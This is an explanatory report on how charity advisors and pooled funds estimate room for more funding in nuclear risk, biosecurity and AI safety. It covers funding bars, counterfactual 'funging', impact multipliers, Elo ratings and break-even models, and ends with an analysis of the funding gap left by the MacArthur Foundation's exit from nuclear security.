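# Charity advisors' estimates of room for more funding in nuclear risk, biosecurity and AI safety

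## What is room for more funding, and who estimates it?

Room for more funding is the amount of extra money an organisation, fund or field could spend on work that still meets a stated standard of value. The term comes from charity evaluation, mostly of health programmes in poor countries. Donors who want to reduce global catastrophic risks now use it too. These risks are events that could kill a large share of humanity or do lasting damage to civilisation, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a disaster involving advanced AI.

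Few donors can judge whether a group that runs unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts could make good use of another $200,000. Some turn to a donor advisor, an organisation that researches causes and charities and recommends gifts but leaves the decision to the donor. Others give to a pooled fund, which collects money from many people and lets its managers choose the grants. In both cases, the advisor or the fund's managers have to estimate room for more funding, even if they never publish a number.

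### Why a good charity may have none

In *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009), written for ordinary donors, the American charity evaluator GiveWell argued that a proven and cheap programme is not reason enough to give, because more money may not produce more of the programme. Its main example was Smile Train, which pays doctors to operate on cleft lips. GiveWell judged that Smile Train had "more money than doctors", and that over half its funds went to activities very different from the ones in its appeals. The Aravind Eye Care System restored sight very cheaply, but it funded free operations with fees from its other patients and spent donations on spectacles and free food, so donors could learn almost nothing from its surgical record about what the next dollar would do.

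GiveWell's *The question of "room for more funding"* lists skilled labour, political support and a suitable population to serve among the things a programme needs besides money. Even where need is severe, more funding may not help. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort had no room for more funding because the Japanese government could afford the best response possible. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, GiveWell could not tell whether there was room, because the need was dire but logistics were holding up much of the relief and extra charities may have been making things worse.

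Donors often try to get round this by earmarking a gift for the programme they like. That rarely works, because the charity can shift its unrestricted money elsewhere and do what it would have done anyway. From late 2009, GiveWell asked charities what they would do at several levels of total funding, and later checked whether they had done it. The answers went out of date quickly. When GiveWell looked in late 2009, VillageReach, a charity that worked on vaccination in Mozambique, had room for several million dollars over six years. By early 2011, donors had met its short-term need, and it had room for about $1.4 million over the next several years.

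### Need, proposals and the funding bar

Room for more funding is the amount that funders could spend on grants that meet their funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which they will still make a grant. A claim that a field "needs" some number of millions can refer to this amount, but it can also refer to amounts different from room for more funding, such as the total cost of unfunded proposals or the cost of solving the problem. Nobody knows what it would cost to solve the problem of nuclear war, and money alone may not solve it.

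A recent round of nuclear grants shows how far apart the figures can be. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers is a joint grantmaking effort whose founding members include two donor advisors, Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants* (2026) reports that the consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications, of which it funded 12, for a total of $5.4 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals in that round at over $68 million. The difference of about $63 million is not a reliable estimate of the funding gap, because "promising" is a looser test than "above the bar" and some applicants may have found money elsewhere. The $5.4 million is no better as an estimate, since it probably reflects what the consortium had to spend as much as what deserved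 support.

GiveWell (2021) defines room for more funding most precisely, as the sum of the giving opportunities it has found that meet a specific cost-effectiveness bar.

An estimate of room for more funding includes only the opportunities an advisor has found. GiveWell's estimate rose from about $200 million in 2020 to an expected $450 million in 2021. GiveWell credited the increase mainly to a larger research team, which grew from seventeen people in 2019 to twenty-two. A low estimate can therefore mean that good projects are scarce, or that too few people have been looking for them.

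GiveWell also adjusts the bar itself to how much money it has, keeping it high when money is short and considering lowering it when money is plentiful. In 2021 it expected to have $560 million available but to find only $450 million of opportunities that met its usual bar, which was eight times the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's cash transfers to poor households. GiveDirectly could easily have absorbed the rest, but GiveWell preferred to hold about $110 million for later years. GiveWell's bar, rather than a lack of poor people to help, limited the room for more funding.

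A single number also doesn't show how quickly the value of extra money falls as funding grows. In *Defining returns functions and funding gaps*, Dalton (2017) distinguishes a returns function, which describes the value of extra money at every level of funding, from a funding gap, which reduces this to one amount. Advisors mostly publish gaps, which are easier to act on, but a gap of $10 million could cover ten equally good projects, or one excellent project and nine that are barely worth funding.

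### A worked example

A hypothetical fund has $500,000 to give away. Its managers have ranked five proposals by the benefit they expect per dollar, measured in points.

| Proposal | Cost | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A | $200,000 | 10 |
| B | $300,000 | 8 |
| C | $250,000 | 6 |
| D | $400,000 | 4 |
| E | $600,000 | 1 |

The budget covers A and B, which leaves $1.25 million of unfunded proposals. If the managers set their bar at 5 points, the fund has room for another $250,000, the cost of C. If they lower the bar to 3, D also qualifies and the room grows to $650,000. At a bar of 7, the fund has no room for more funding, even though the same three applicants remain unfunded.

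C is the marginal grant here, meaning the fund would make it only with additional money. A new donation would therefore fund C, at 6 points per dollar. The fund's past grants average 8.8 points per dollar, so a donor who judges the fund by its record will overestimate what a new donation would achieve.

If another foundation would have paid for C anyway, the fund's room for more funding drops from $250,000 to nothing at a bar of 5, and from $650,000 to $400,000 at a bar of 3. A donor who still pays for C saves the foundation $250,000, and what the gift achieves depends on what the foundation does with that money. GiveWell calls this "funging". The broader idea is counterfactual impact, the difference a donation makes compared with what would have happened without it, including what other funders would have paid for.

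Usually nobody is certain what the other foundation would have done. If the chance that it would have paid is *p*, and its next-best use of the money is worth 2 points per dollar, then a dollar given to C is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 6 − 4*p*, points. When *p* is 50%, that is 4 points, below the bar of 5. C clears the bar only if *p* is 25% or less. An advisor can therefore be right about a project's quality and still give bad advice because it guessed wrong about another funder's plans.

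The other funder can also be a government. GiveWell gives the example of a $10 million vaccination grant in a fictional country. The grant at first looks almost 20 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, above a threshold of 10. But if the government might have paid for the vaccines itself, the grant could partly free up public money for something else, and the first estimate is too high.

Funders also don't always have a reason to be open about their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill the same gap entirely. If either learns that the other will pay, their best move is to support something else instead. Each therefore gains by keeping quiet, which makes *p* hard for anyone else to estimate.

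### The funders and advisors

In these fields, the other foundation is very often Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in 2017. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. It now also wants to direct money from other donors, and it directed over $100 million from outside Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the name change. Its causes include biosecurity and AI safety, so an advisor that recommends a project in either field has to ask why Coefficient Giving hasn't already funded it.

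Founders Pledge, which started in 2015, advises entrepreneurs and had over 2,050 members by April 2025. Its pooled Global Catastrophic Risks Fund covers nuclear risk and conflict between great powers, AI safety and biosecurity, with a portion set aside for experiments. According to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, Founders Pledge aims to fill gaps where the largest funders' money is too slow, too constrained by politics or too closely tied to particular people. In biosecurity, though, it works alongside Coefficient Giving and tries to bring in new donors.

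Members pay no fee for any of this, but their donations covered about a third of Founders Pledge's operating costs in 2024. Foundations, including Open Philanthropy, and companies such as Pictet also support it. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2023)* lists one grant of $2.25 million. Founders Pledge reports that it also receives money from Pledge Ventures, a venture fund that invests in members' companies and donates 85% of its carried interest (the fund managers' share of the profits).

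Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, works mainly with very large donors and has grantmaking programmes in AI and nuclear weapons policy. It directed over $50 million in 2025, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Anyone can give to its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, but reports on its private funds go directly to the donors, partly so that those funds can support confidential or risky projects, according to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*. This is reasonable given the work, but it makes the estimates hard for others to check. Longview's public fund across all three fields, the Emerging Challenges Fund, was always small by comparison. It has granted just over $3.5 million since August 2022, according to Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, and Longview is now closing it to concentrate on major donors.

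Longview's services are also free. Its Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Longview Philanthropy*, names Open Philanthropy and several wealthy individuals as funders of its operations. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* lists a $500,000 grant in April 2022 to support the nuclear grantmaking of Carl Robichaud, who runs that programme, and a grant of nearly $16 million in October 2024 for operating costs.

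The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pooled fund under EA Funds, which is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It began in 2017 with a broad brief to improve the long-run future, and in recent years it spent mostly on AI risk. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), its managers spent most of their time on AI research, AI policy or running organisations and chose grants on the side, and many of the grants were small awards to individuals. The fund's money came from donors, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $3.5 million in matching funds. EA Funds said that year that it and Open Philanthropy had shared staff and were trying to separate. The fund closed in August 2026, and EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund under new management.

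Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has helped to pay for all three of the advisors that tell other donors what it has missed. Their views are therefore less independent of one another than they would seem from a list of separate organisations. This isn't proof of bias, since Coefficient Giving says openly that it wants more donors in these fields and better advice for them. Each advisor also has a standing reason to find gaps, because it has little to offer donors if it has nothing to recommend.

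Charity evaluators currently get little outside review. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, also assesses evaluators. For catastrophic risk, it had relied since 2023 on the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, both of which are closing. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It lists the Founders Pledge fund and the Transformative AI Fund as options but does not yet recommend them.

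### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022 these fields had a second very large funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried. Its Future Fund backed ambitious projects in areas such as biosecurity and AI safety. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reports that in March 2022 FTX planned to give $1 billion through the fund, at $100 million a year.

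In November the news site CoinDesk reported that FTX's sister company, Alameda Research, held too many of its assets in a token that FTX had issued. FTX ran into a liquidity crisis within days, and Bankman-Fried lost nearly 94% of his wealth. On November 10 the Future Fund's staff resigned. They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to, so organisations that had planned around that money had to look for funding elsewhere.

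In the worked example, if the other foundation disappears, nobody else will pay for C, so at a bar of 5 the fund's room for more funding rises from zero back to $250,000. But the remaining funders face more requests with the same money and may well raise their bars. At a bar of 7, C would be excluded again. Losing a big donor can therefore raise or lower an advisor's estimate, depending on whether the advisor keeps its bar the same.

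## How do advisors work out whether more money would help?

An advisor that sees room for more funding claims both that further work would be valuable and that somebody could do it if the money arrived. Most of the published methods address the first claim. Christian Ruhl, who manages the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, used nearly all of them in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), a guide for nuclear donors. Ruhl counts existing grants, interviews experts, looks for features that make some grants better than others, and estimates what it costs to save a life. The second claim depends mostly on the budgets and plans of individual charities.

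### Counting existing grants

Founders Pledge judges neglectedness (how little money or effort a problem receives relative to its size) by how well funded the problem is, according to its *Our methodology*. For nuclear work, Ruhl used the Peace and Security Funding Index, a public database of grants. He read the descriptions of grants under "nuclear issues", sorted the grants by type of work, and checked the result against Open Philanthropy's grants database and other funders' websites.

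Ruhl says that he may have mislabelled some grants and that the index probably misses others, especially outside the United States. The categories are also loose. The largest single grant under "nuclear issues" came from a US government agency and paid to store spent reactor fuel in Maryland, which has little to do with preventing nuclear war.

Even an accurate count of funding doesn't show why funders gave so little. They may have overlooked good work, or they may have considered it and decided it wasn't promising. Founders Pledge's 2021 report, *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, suggests that researchers look for a bias that would explain the low funding, such as environmentalists' long-standing dislike of nuclear power, and ask whether experts consider the work important. These checks help, but researchers could find a bias to explain almost any gap.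 Ruhl lists eight possible reasons why funders avoid work on what happens after a first nuclear weapon is used. One is a belief that nobody could stop such a war from escalating, which would be a good reason to avoid the work if it were true.

Advisors must also decide whose money to count. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Vasco Grilo objected that Ruhl had looked only at past spending. If the annual chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 0.1% and the world would spend $1 trillion on limiting the damage once it started, expected spending on that work is $1 billion a year. Even if a dollar spent beforehand does 30 times as much good, that $1 billion is equivalent to about $33 million a year of early spending, roughly what philanthropists spend on preventing nuclear war. Work on limiting the damage would then no longer look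 especially neglected.

Ruhl replied that most of this money would come too late. A nuclear war could escalate much faster than funders can act, some technologies take years to develop, and the financial system might not survive to transfer the money. His colleague Johannes Ackva thought money spent early was more likely to do thousands of times as much good as money spent late than 30 times as much. If the multiplier is 1,000, Grilo's $1 billion would do only as much good as $1 million spent early. The reply is convincing for projects like a crisis hotline, which has to exist before the crisis to be of use, but less convincing for food aid to survivors.

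### Asking experts

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher starts with prepared questions and follows up on the answers. According to Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation*, researchers first spend between two days and two months reading. They then ask experts about whatever they couldn't resolve, note where the experts disagree, and try to trace the evidence behind each opinion.

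Interviews are a good way to check funding estimates. Ruhl had estimated that at most one nuclear grant dollar in thirty went to work on what happens after nuclear weapons are first used in a conflict. James Acton, who co-directs a nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that even this seemed too high.

Some of the dollar figures come partly from potential grantees. Ruhl recommends research on deterrence between the United States, Russia and China. He estimates that a good project at one institution would cost $250,000 to $500,000 a year, and that $1 million to $10 million a year across several institutions would achieve much more. This is close to an estimate of room for more funding. Ruhl based it on earlier grants and on conversations with experts and potential grantees, so some of the people who told him what the work would cost might be paid to do it. That's hard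 to avoid, since hardly anyone else would know, but it is a reason to expect the figures to be too high.

Experts' knowledge in this field is also unusually limited, because nobody has experience of a war between nuclear-armed states that escalated to nuclear use. Ruhl calls their theories "untested and often untestable". An expert can probably say which research groups are competent and which are about to run out of money, but it is much harder to know whether a group's work would make war less likely. Interviewing ten experts doesn't help much with that question if they all learned the same theory.

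Founders Pledge tries to correct for this with outside review. The nuclear guide includes short reviews by James Scouras of Johns Hopkins University and Matthew Gentzel of Longview Philanthropy. Both reviews are favourable, and neither examines the cost estimates. Both men had also advised Ruhl during the project, and Gentzel works for another charity advisor in the same small field.

### Impact multipliers

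An impact multiplier is a feature of a grant that an advisor expects to raise its effect per dollar. Founders Pledge relies on multipliers where it has too few numbers for an ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis. It asks a list of mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether a project focuses on the largest wars, whether it could change what a great power does or how a government spends its budget, and whether other funders neglect it for bad reasons. It gives priority to projects that get several yeses.

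Ruhl gives the example of a nuclear terrorist attack that would kill 100,000 people and an all-out nuclear war that would kill 1 billion. Preventing the war is 10,000 times as valuable, all else equal. All else is unlikely to be equal, and the advantage would disappear if the terrorist attack were 100 times as likely and a donor's money were 100 times as good at reducing its probability. Ruhl acknowledges that tractability is crucial. A donor can use the multiplier to decide where to look first, but someone still has to find out whether any project in that area works.

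Multipliers can also overlap, so the climate guide warns against simply multiplying them together. In nuclear policy, the great powers have the largest military budgets, so a project that could influence a great power will often also score for influencing a large budget. An advisor who gives each feature a factor of 10 would get a combined multiplier of 100, when the real advantage might be closer to 10.

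Founders Pledge has tried several ways of turning such judgements into scores, and its *How we use Elo ratings to evaluate long-term funding opportunities* describes those that failed. Its researchers used to meet and rate grants in "Petrov points", named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile alarm in 1983. One point meant that each million dollars would improve the value of the whole future by one hundred-millionth of a percent. The ratings took a great deal of staff time, and Founders Pledge concluded that they were unavoidably subjective. It then tried to quantify the multipliers themselves, but found the results too uncertain and complicated to rely on.

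The current system rates grants in a similar way to chess players. Researchers compare two grants at a time and use the multipliers to decide which one wins. The winner gains points from the loser, and gains more if it had the lower rating. Each grant starts with 1,000 points, and Founders Pledge treats a lead of 200 points as a tenfold difference in impact.

This is a quick and sensible way to keep many rough judgements consistent. Treating a 200-point lead as a tenfold difference in value is harder to defend. In chess, a 200-point lead means that the stronger player should score about 76% against the weaker one. But a grant that is 76% likely to win a comparison could be only slightly better than the other, if the researchers are fairly sure that it is better. The researchers also decide which grant wins, whereas chess games have undisputed winners. Founders Pledge keeps its ratings confidential,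 and a rating would not show how much money a charity needs.

### The Nunn-Lugar calculation

Ruhl does offer a number for influence on government budgets, from the end of the Cold War. As the Soviet Union collapsed, American experts worried that some of its nuclear weapons would end up in the wrong hands. Two foundations, Carnegie Corporation and MacArthur, paid for research on the problem, including a 1991 report by the Harvard professor Ash Carter, who later became US defence secretary. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar were already considering legislation, and Carter advised on the drafting. The resulting programme helped to eliminate more than 7,500 nuclear warheads.

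Founders Pledge estimates that the foundations spent $5 million to $10 million, and it uses the higher figure. The US government spent over $5 billion on the programme between 1992 and 2005. If the foundations deserve 10% of the credit, they were responsible for $500 million of that spending, which is 50 times what they spent themselves. By the same method, they eliminated about 75 warheads for every million dollars they spent.

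The cost is partly a guess. Ruhl explains in a note that MacArthur made a $5 million grant for a five-year project in 1989, and he assumes that Carnegie gave a similar amount. There is even less evidence for the 10% share of credit, which Ruhl calls subjective. According to the historical work he cites, Nunn might have pursued the programme without any philanthropy, but the grants probably sped it up. If they brought the law forward by six months, the foundations should get credit for six months of earlier work on securing weapons, not for a share of fourteen years' spending. That earlier work might have been extremely valuable in 1991. The multiplier falls to 5 if the foundations get 1% of the credit, and to 1 if they get 0.2%.

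*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* offers one way to constrain the guess. It recommends reducing an impact estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result required. The two foundations would get 10% of the credit if they were two of twenty equally necessary parties. With fifty such parties, they would get 4%, and the multiplier would be 20. It isn't obvious how to count the parties, since the programme needed a majority in Congress and the cooperation of several post-Soviet governments.

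A bigger problem is that Ruhl chose the case because it succeeded. Foundations pay for many policy reports, and most don't lead to a $5 billion programme. If foundations made fifty grants of this size and only this one worked, the multiplier across all fifty would be 1. Ruhl doesn't count the failures. Still, advocacy doesn't need to succeed often. If one grant in ten worked as well as this one, the average multiplier would be 5. The case is therefore a decent argument for trying to influence governments, but a donor shouldn't expect $50 of government money for each dollar given today.

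The multiplier also measures money moved, and Ruhl says that for his purposes it doesn't matter whether the programme reduced the risk of catastrophic nuclear war. That is reasonable if the aim is to show how a small grant can move a large budget, but a donor who wants to reduce the risk also needs to know what the budget achieved.

Even if 50 were exactly right, it would be an average for the money the foundations spent when the problem was new and two senators were looking for a plan. Spending another $10 million on reports on the same subject in 1992, after the law had passed, would probably have achieved much less, even though the average for the first $10 million would have been the same.

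### Robust diversification

When researchers can't tell which strategy works best, they can choose a combination that is unlikely to fail completely. Founders Pledge developed a version of this approach for climate donations and calls it robust diversification. The first of its two parts is to combine strategies whose uncertainties are negatively correlated, so that if one turns out badly, the other will probably turn out well. For example, Founders Pledge pairs support for new clean technology with efforts to stop countries from building long-lived fossil fuel plants. New technology helps least where such plants already exist, which is where preventing them would have mattered most.

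In a toy example, strategies A and B each have a 50% chance of producing 10 points per dollar and a 50% chance of producing nothing. If their chances are independent, a donor who splits the money equally gets nothing a quarter of the time. If B works exactly when A fails, the same donor always gets 5 points per dollar. Negative correlation therefore makes the result more predictable but doesn't raise the expected value, which is 5 points per dollar in both cases and also if the donor puts everything into A.

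The second part, a preference for strategies that still work in the worst cases, is better justified. The climate guide puts the probability of about 5°C of warming at 3%, and that of an optimistic 1–1.5°C at 9.5%. It also estimates that extra emissions do 28 times as much damage in the hotter world. The 5°C scenario therefore accounts for almost nine times as much of the expected damage from extra emissions, so a strategy that works in that scenario is worth more than the scenario's low probability suggests.

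For nuclear risk, Ruhl concludes that donors should support efforts to limit a nuclear war as well as efforts to prevent one. The two are complementary, because limiting a war matters only if prevention has failed. But some critics fear that preparing to contain a nuclear war would make leaders more willing to risk one. Ruhl thinks researchers should study that danger, and he points out that disarmament could backfire too, for example if states replaced their nuclear weapons with biological ones. He may be right about both, but diversification protects a donor much less when some of the strategies could be making things worse, and the case for diversifying doesn't establish how much money the combination can absorb.

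### The break-even model

In a break-even analysis, the researcher works out how much a grant would have to reduce a risk to match a benchmark such as cash transfers to poor households, rather than estimating how much it does reduce the risk. The reader can then judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

Ruhl includes such a model in an appendix, next to an ordinary estimate of the cost per life saved. He uses forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website, to derive an annual probability that nuclear war kills at least 10% of humanity. He assumes a population of 9 billion and counts 900 million deaths in most of these wars. In May 2023 the forecasters gave a 5% chance that such a catastrophe would kill more than 95% of people, and for that case he counts 8.55 billion deaths. That case accounts for a third of the expected deaths.

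Ruhl then supposes that donors double philanthropic spending on nuclear security, at a cost of $32.1 million, the Peace and Security Funding Index's total for 2021. He assumes that this lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1% in relative terms, which he calls a "highly subjective input" on which the entire calculation depends. The model then calculates a cost per life saved, converts lives into a measure of wellbeing, and finds the reduction in risk that would make the spending as cost-effective as cash transfers. A reader who later discussed the model with Ruhl put its result at about $1,550 per life saved. That implies about 20,700 lives saved for each year of doubled spending, and about 2 million expected deaths a year without it.

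In a simpler version of the calculation, suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 10% of 9 billion people. That is 900 million deaths if the war happens, or an expected 900,000 a year. A relative cut of 1% in the risk would save 9,000 expected lives, and dividing $32.1 million by 9,000 gives about $3,570 per life. The cost per life is inversely proportional to the assumed cut, so halving the cut would double the cost.

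| Relative cut in risk | Expected lives saved per year | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | $357 |
| 1% | 9,000 | $3,570 |
| 0.1% | 900 | $35,700 |
| 0.01% | 90 | $357,000 |

Ruhl uses a cost of $3,845 per life saved for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. To match that, the $32.1 million would have to save about 8,350 lives in expectation, which requires a relative cut of 0.93%. If the true figure is 1%, nuclear philanthropy saves slightly more lives per dollar than bednets, but if it is 0.1%, it saves about a ninth as many.

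A 1% cut lowers the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.099%, or one fewer war every 100,000 years, which nobody could detect by observation. The probability of war is nearly as hard to pin down. Ruhl cites an estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, of around 1% a year for nuclear war of any kind, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. If the range for catastrophic wars is as wide, that alone makes the cost per life saved uncertain by a factor of 100.

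Models of this type can therefore produce very different answers. *Shallow report on nuclear war arsenal limitation* estimates that lobbying for limits on nuclear arsenals is about 5,000 times as cost-effective as one of GiveWell's top charities. A closely related model estimates that lobbying for complete nuclear disarmament is about 40% as cost-effective as a top charity.

Ruhl says that readers shouldn't take his model literally. He calls it a first draft, and his spreadsheet lets readers substitute their own inputs. He also notes that it leaves out any effect on later generations, which for many donors in this field is the main reason to care. The model is useful for showing that even a tiny reduction in risk could justify the money because the possible death toll is so large, but it can't show that donations would reduce the risk at all.

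The average cost per life saved is also a poor guide to what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose that doubling the field's funding would cut the risk by 1%, but that the first $10 million achieves 80% of this because it pays for the best projects. Those projects save 7,200 expected lives at about $1,390 each. The other $22.1 million saves 1,800, at about $12,280 each. The average is still $3,570, but a donor who gives after the first $10 million pays more than three times that per life.

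Ruhl's model also applies the 1% to any doubling of spending, whatever the doubling costs. If the field were spending only $16 million a year, doubling that would cost half as much, and the estimated cost per life would halve even though nuclear risk was the same. That makes sense if each doubling has the same effect, but Ruhl offers no evidence that it does. The starting amount is also uncertain. He uses $32.1 million for 2021, and he later told the careers charity 80,000 Hours to expect about $32 million a year after MacArthur, the field's largest funder, had left.

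### Reviewing a charity's budget and plans

Advisors ultimately have to assess individual organisations. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to charity* lists room for more funding among its criteria, along with the charity's track record, team and future projects. Founders Pledge's researchers usually spend around 20 days evaluating an organisation they go on to recommend.

Advisors work this out partly by separating fixed costs from variable ones. Imagine a charity that organises unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. It spends $300,000 a year on staff and an office, plus $50,000 on each of four meetings. The average meeting costs $125,000, but a fifth would cost only $50,000, so the average understates what the next donation could achieve. A sixth might require another organiser at $100,000, for a total of $150,000. If the Chinese experts have time for only six meetings a year,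 the charity couldn't use money for a seventh.

Founders Pledge recognises all of these patterns. It cites the expansion of the Clean Air Task Force, a climate group, as a case where new money achieved more than earlier money. It also thinks that charities with no use for extra funding, especially famous ones, are more common than donors realise. For this reason, it tends not to recommend charities that are unusually good at raising money.

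A charity's own budget is the most direct evidence an advisor can get about how much it could spend. The main weakness of this evidence is that the charity writes the budget and wants the grant. Few directors will tell a funder that they have enough money, and a charity that plans to hire three researchers may not manage to. An advisor can ask what the charity would do at several levels of funding and later compare the answers with what happened, as GiveWell did. Founders Pledge also forecasts how much each charity it recommends will raise in the following year, which is useful because it can later compare the forecast with the result. But these forecasts are internal, so donors can't easily judge their accuracy.

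A budget also shows only what the charity will do, not whether that will reduce the risk. For grants to reduce conflict between great powers, Founders Pledge connects the activity to the risk with what it calls "legal-style" reasoning, in which one researcher builds a case for the grant and others try to refute it. It says it recommends only grants with a watertight case. That standard is hard to meet when a grant depends on a long chain of events. If a series of talks must succeed at five separate steps to make war less likely, and each step has an 80% chance, all five will succeed only about a third of the time.

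## How large is the funding gap in nuclear risk reduction?

The MacArthur Foundation was the largest private funder of work on nuclear risk when it decided to leave the field, and advisors still cite its exit as a main reason the field is short of money. They disagree about how much money the field lost, and even an exact figure would be only a rough guide to how much a new donor could usefully spend.

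### MacArthur's exit

From 2015, the MacArthur Foundation treated nuclear risk as one of its "big bets", which were large, time-limited programmes. The goal was to end the production and stockpiling of the material that fuels nuclear weapons, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. MacArthur reviewed the strategy in late 2020 and ended the programme earlier than planned. It then put roughly $30 million into a three-year "capstone" meant to strengthen the field before MacArthur left, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

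The date of the MacArthur Foundation's exit depends on what one counts. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives 2020, but MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Grant Guidelines* say the foundation made its final capstone grants in 2022 and expected the projects to finish in 2024. A count of new grants would show no MacArthur money in 2023, even though its grantees were still spending it.

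MacArthur's reasons for leaving also matter to donors, because there is less reason to replace grants that weren't working. An outside evaluation of the big bet found no clear path from the work on weapons material to the results MacArthur wanted. The timing had also been bad, since the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. However, the evaluators warned readers not to apply their findings to the nuclear field in general. The evaluation is a reason to doubt one strategy, but it provides little evidence about the rest of what MacArthur funded. Others attribute the exit mainly to internal politics and shifting priorities at the foundation.

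The capstone included $12.8 million of flexible support for ten "anchor" organisations. By mid-2024 all ten had looked for replacement money, and nearly half had found some. A couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis, a couple were confident, and most were anxious but hopeful. This is better than many people had feared, though the replacement money could be a small fraction of the original grant, and the interviews ended before the groups had gone long without MacArthur's funding.

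### Three estimates of MacArthur's share

*New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* gives two figures for MacArthur's share of the field's funding. The Peace and Security Funding Index puts it at 54% of $51.9 million in 2018, while ORS Impact, an evaluation firm that MacArthur hired, puts it at 45% of $81 million.

Founders Pledge puts MacArthur's share lower, at 32%. Its researchers looked into MacArthur's exit at the request of its Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money for later use. The fund also helped to pay for a report by Alexandra Toma, who had worked at the Peace and Security Funders Group, the network behind the index. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) estimates that MacArthur gave about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that private philanthropy provided each year between 2014 and 2020.

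Multiplying out the shares shows how different these estimates are.

| Estimate | Whole field | MacArthur | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding index, 2018 | $51.9 million | $28.0 million | $23.9 million |
| ORS Impact | $81 million | $36.5 million | $44.5 million |
| Toma, yearly average for 2014–2020 | $47 million | $15 million | $32 million |

The index and Toma draw on the same database, so most of the difference between 54% and 32% probably comes from the choice of years. In 2018 MacArthur gave almost twice its average, while the other funders together gave about a quarter less than their average. If they had given their average of $32 million, MacArthur's share would have been 47%.

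Multi-year grants can produce swings like this. Suppose a foundation supports its grantees at a steady $15 million a year, but awards the money in two-year grants totaling $30 million every even year. Other funders award $32 million every year. If the database records each grant in full in the year it is awarded, the foundation's share is 48% in even years and zero in odd years, although its support makes up 32% of the field's funding throughout.

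The ORS Impact figure is harder to explain. A broader definition of the field could account for the extra money from other funders, for example if it included foreign foundations or peace groups that work on nuclear weapons only part of the time. Researchers could also classify some of MacArthur's own grants as either nuclear risk or energy, such as the $3.1 million of the capstone it spent on the security consequences of expanding nuclear power to fight climate change. But no definition easily explains $36.5 million from MacArthur in a normal year, since it gave the field only about $100 million from 2015 to 2020. The $81 million may cover more than one year, though this is a guess. If it covers two, MacArthur gave about $18 million a year in a field of about $40 million, which is close to the other evidence.

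MacArthur's own total, $100 million over six years, is the best check on all three. It works out to just under $17 million a year, and Inside Philanthropy puts the annual figure at around $20 million, so the field probably lost $15 million to $20 million a year. If everyone else gave $32 million, MacArthur's share was between 32% and 38% of the total. The 54% figure may be accurate for 2018, but a donor who takes it to mean that the field lost half its income will overestimate the loss.

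Longview now puts philanthropic funding for nuclear risk reduction at about $45 million a year worldwide. Funding therefore appears to have almost recovered from MacArthur's exit, but Longview also says that nobody ever fully replaced the money. Inflation could explain part of the discrepancy. US consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, the middle of Toma's period, so $47 million then had the buying power of about $63 million today. The two counts may also cover different funders and different kinds of work. Longview considers less than half of the $45 million relevant to the worst risks, so work on those risks receives under $22.5 million a year.

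### The gap that tripled in six months

In June 2022, Toma expected the gap to be much smaller than the $15 million a year that the field would lose from MacArthur. MacArthur planned to give about $10 million a year until 2023, and Longview expected to give about $10 million a year through its new programme, so funding would stay roughly level until MacArthur's capstone ended. After that, Longview's $10 million would only partly replace MacArthur's $15 million, leaving the field with $42 million a year, about $5 million less than before.

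Longview's commitment was looser than this calculation implies, because it had no fixed budget. It had hired Carl Robichaud, who had run the nuclear programme at Carnegie Corporation, and was looking for a second grantmaker. Longview expected to be able to fund $10 million of grants if the two of them could find or create enough that fitted its programme's priorities, and it thought it could go well beyond that if the early work justified it. By then it had made one grant, of $1.6 million, to the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank. The $10 million was a guess at how much good work two people might find, rather than a total of projects already identified.

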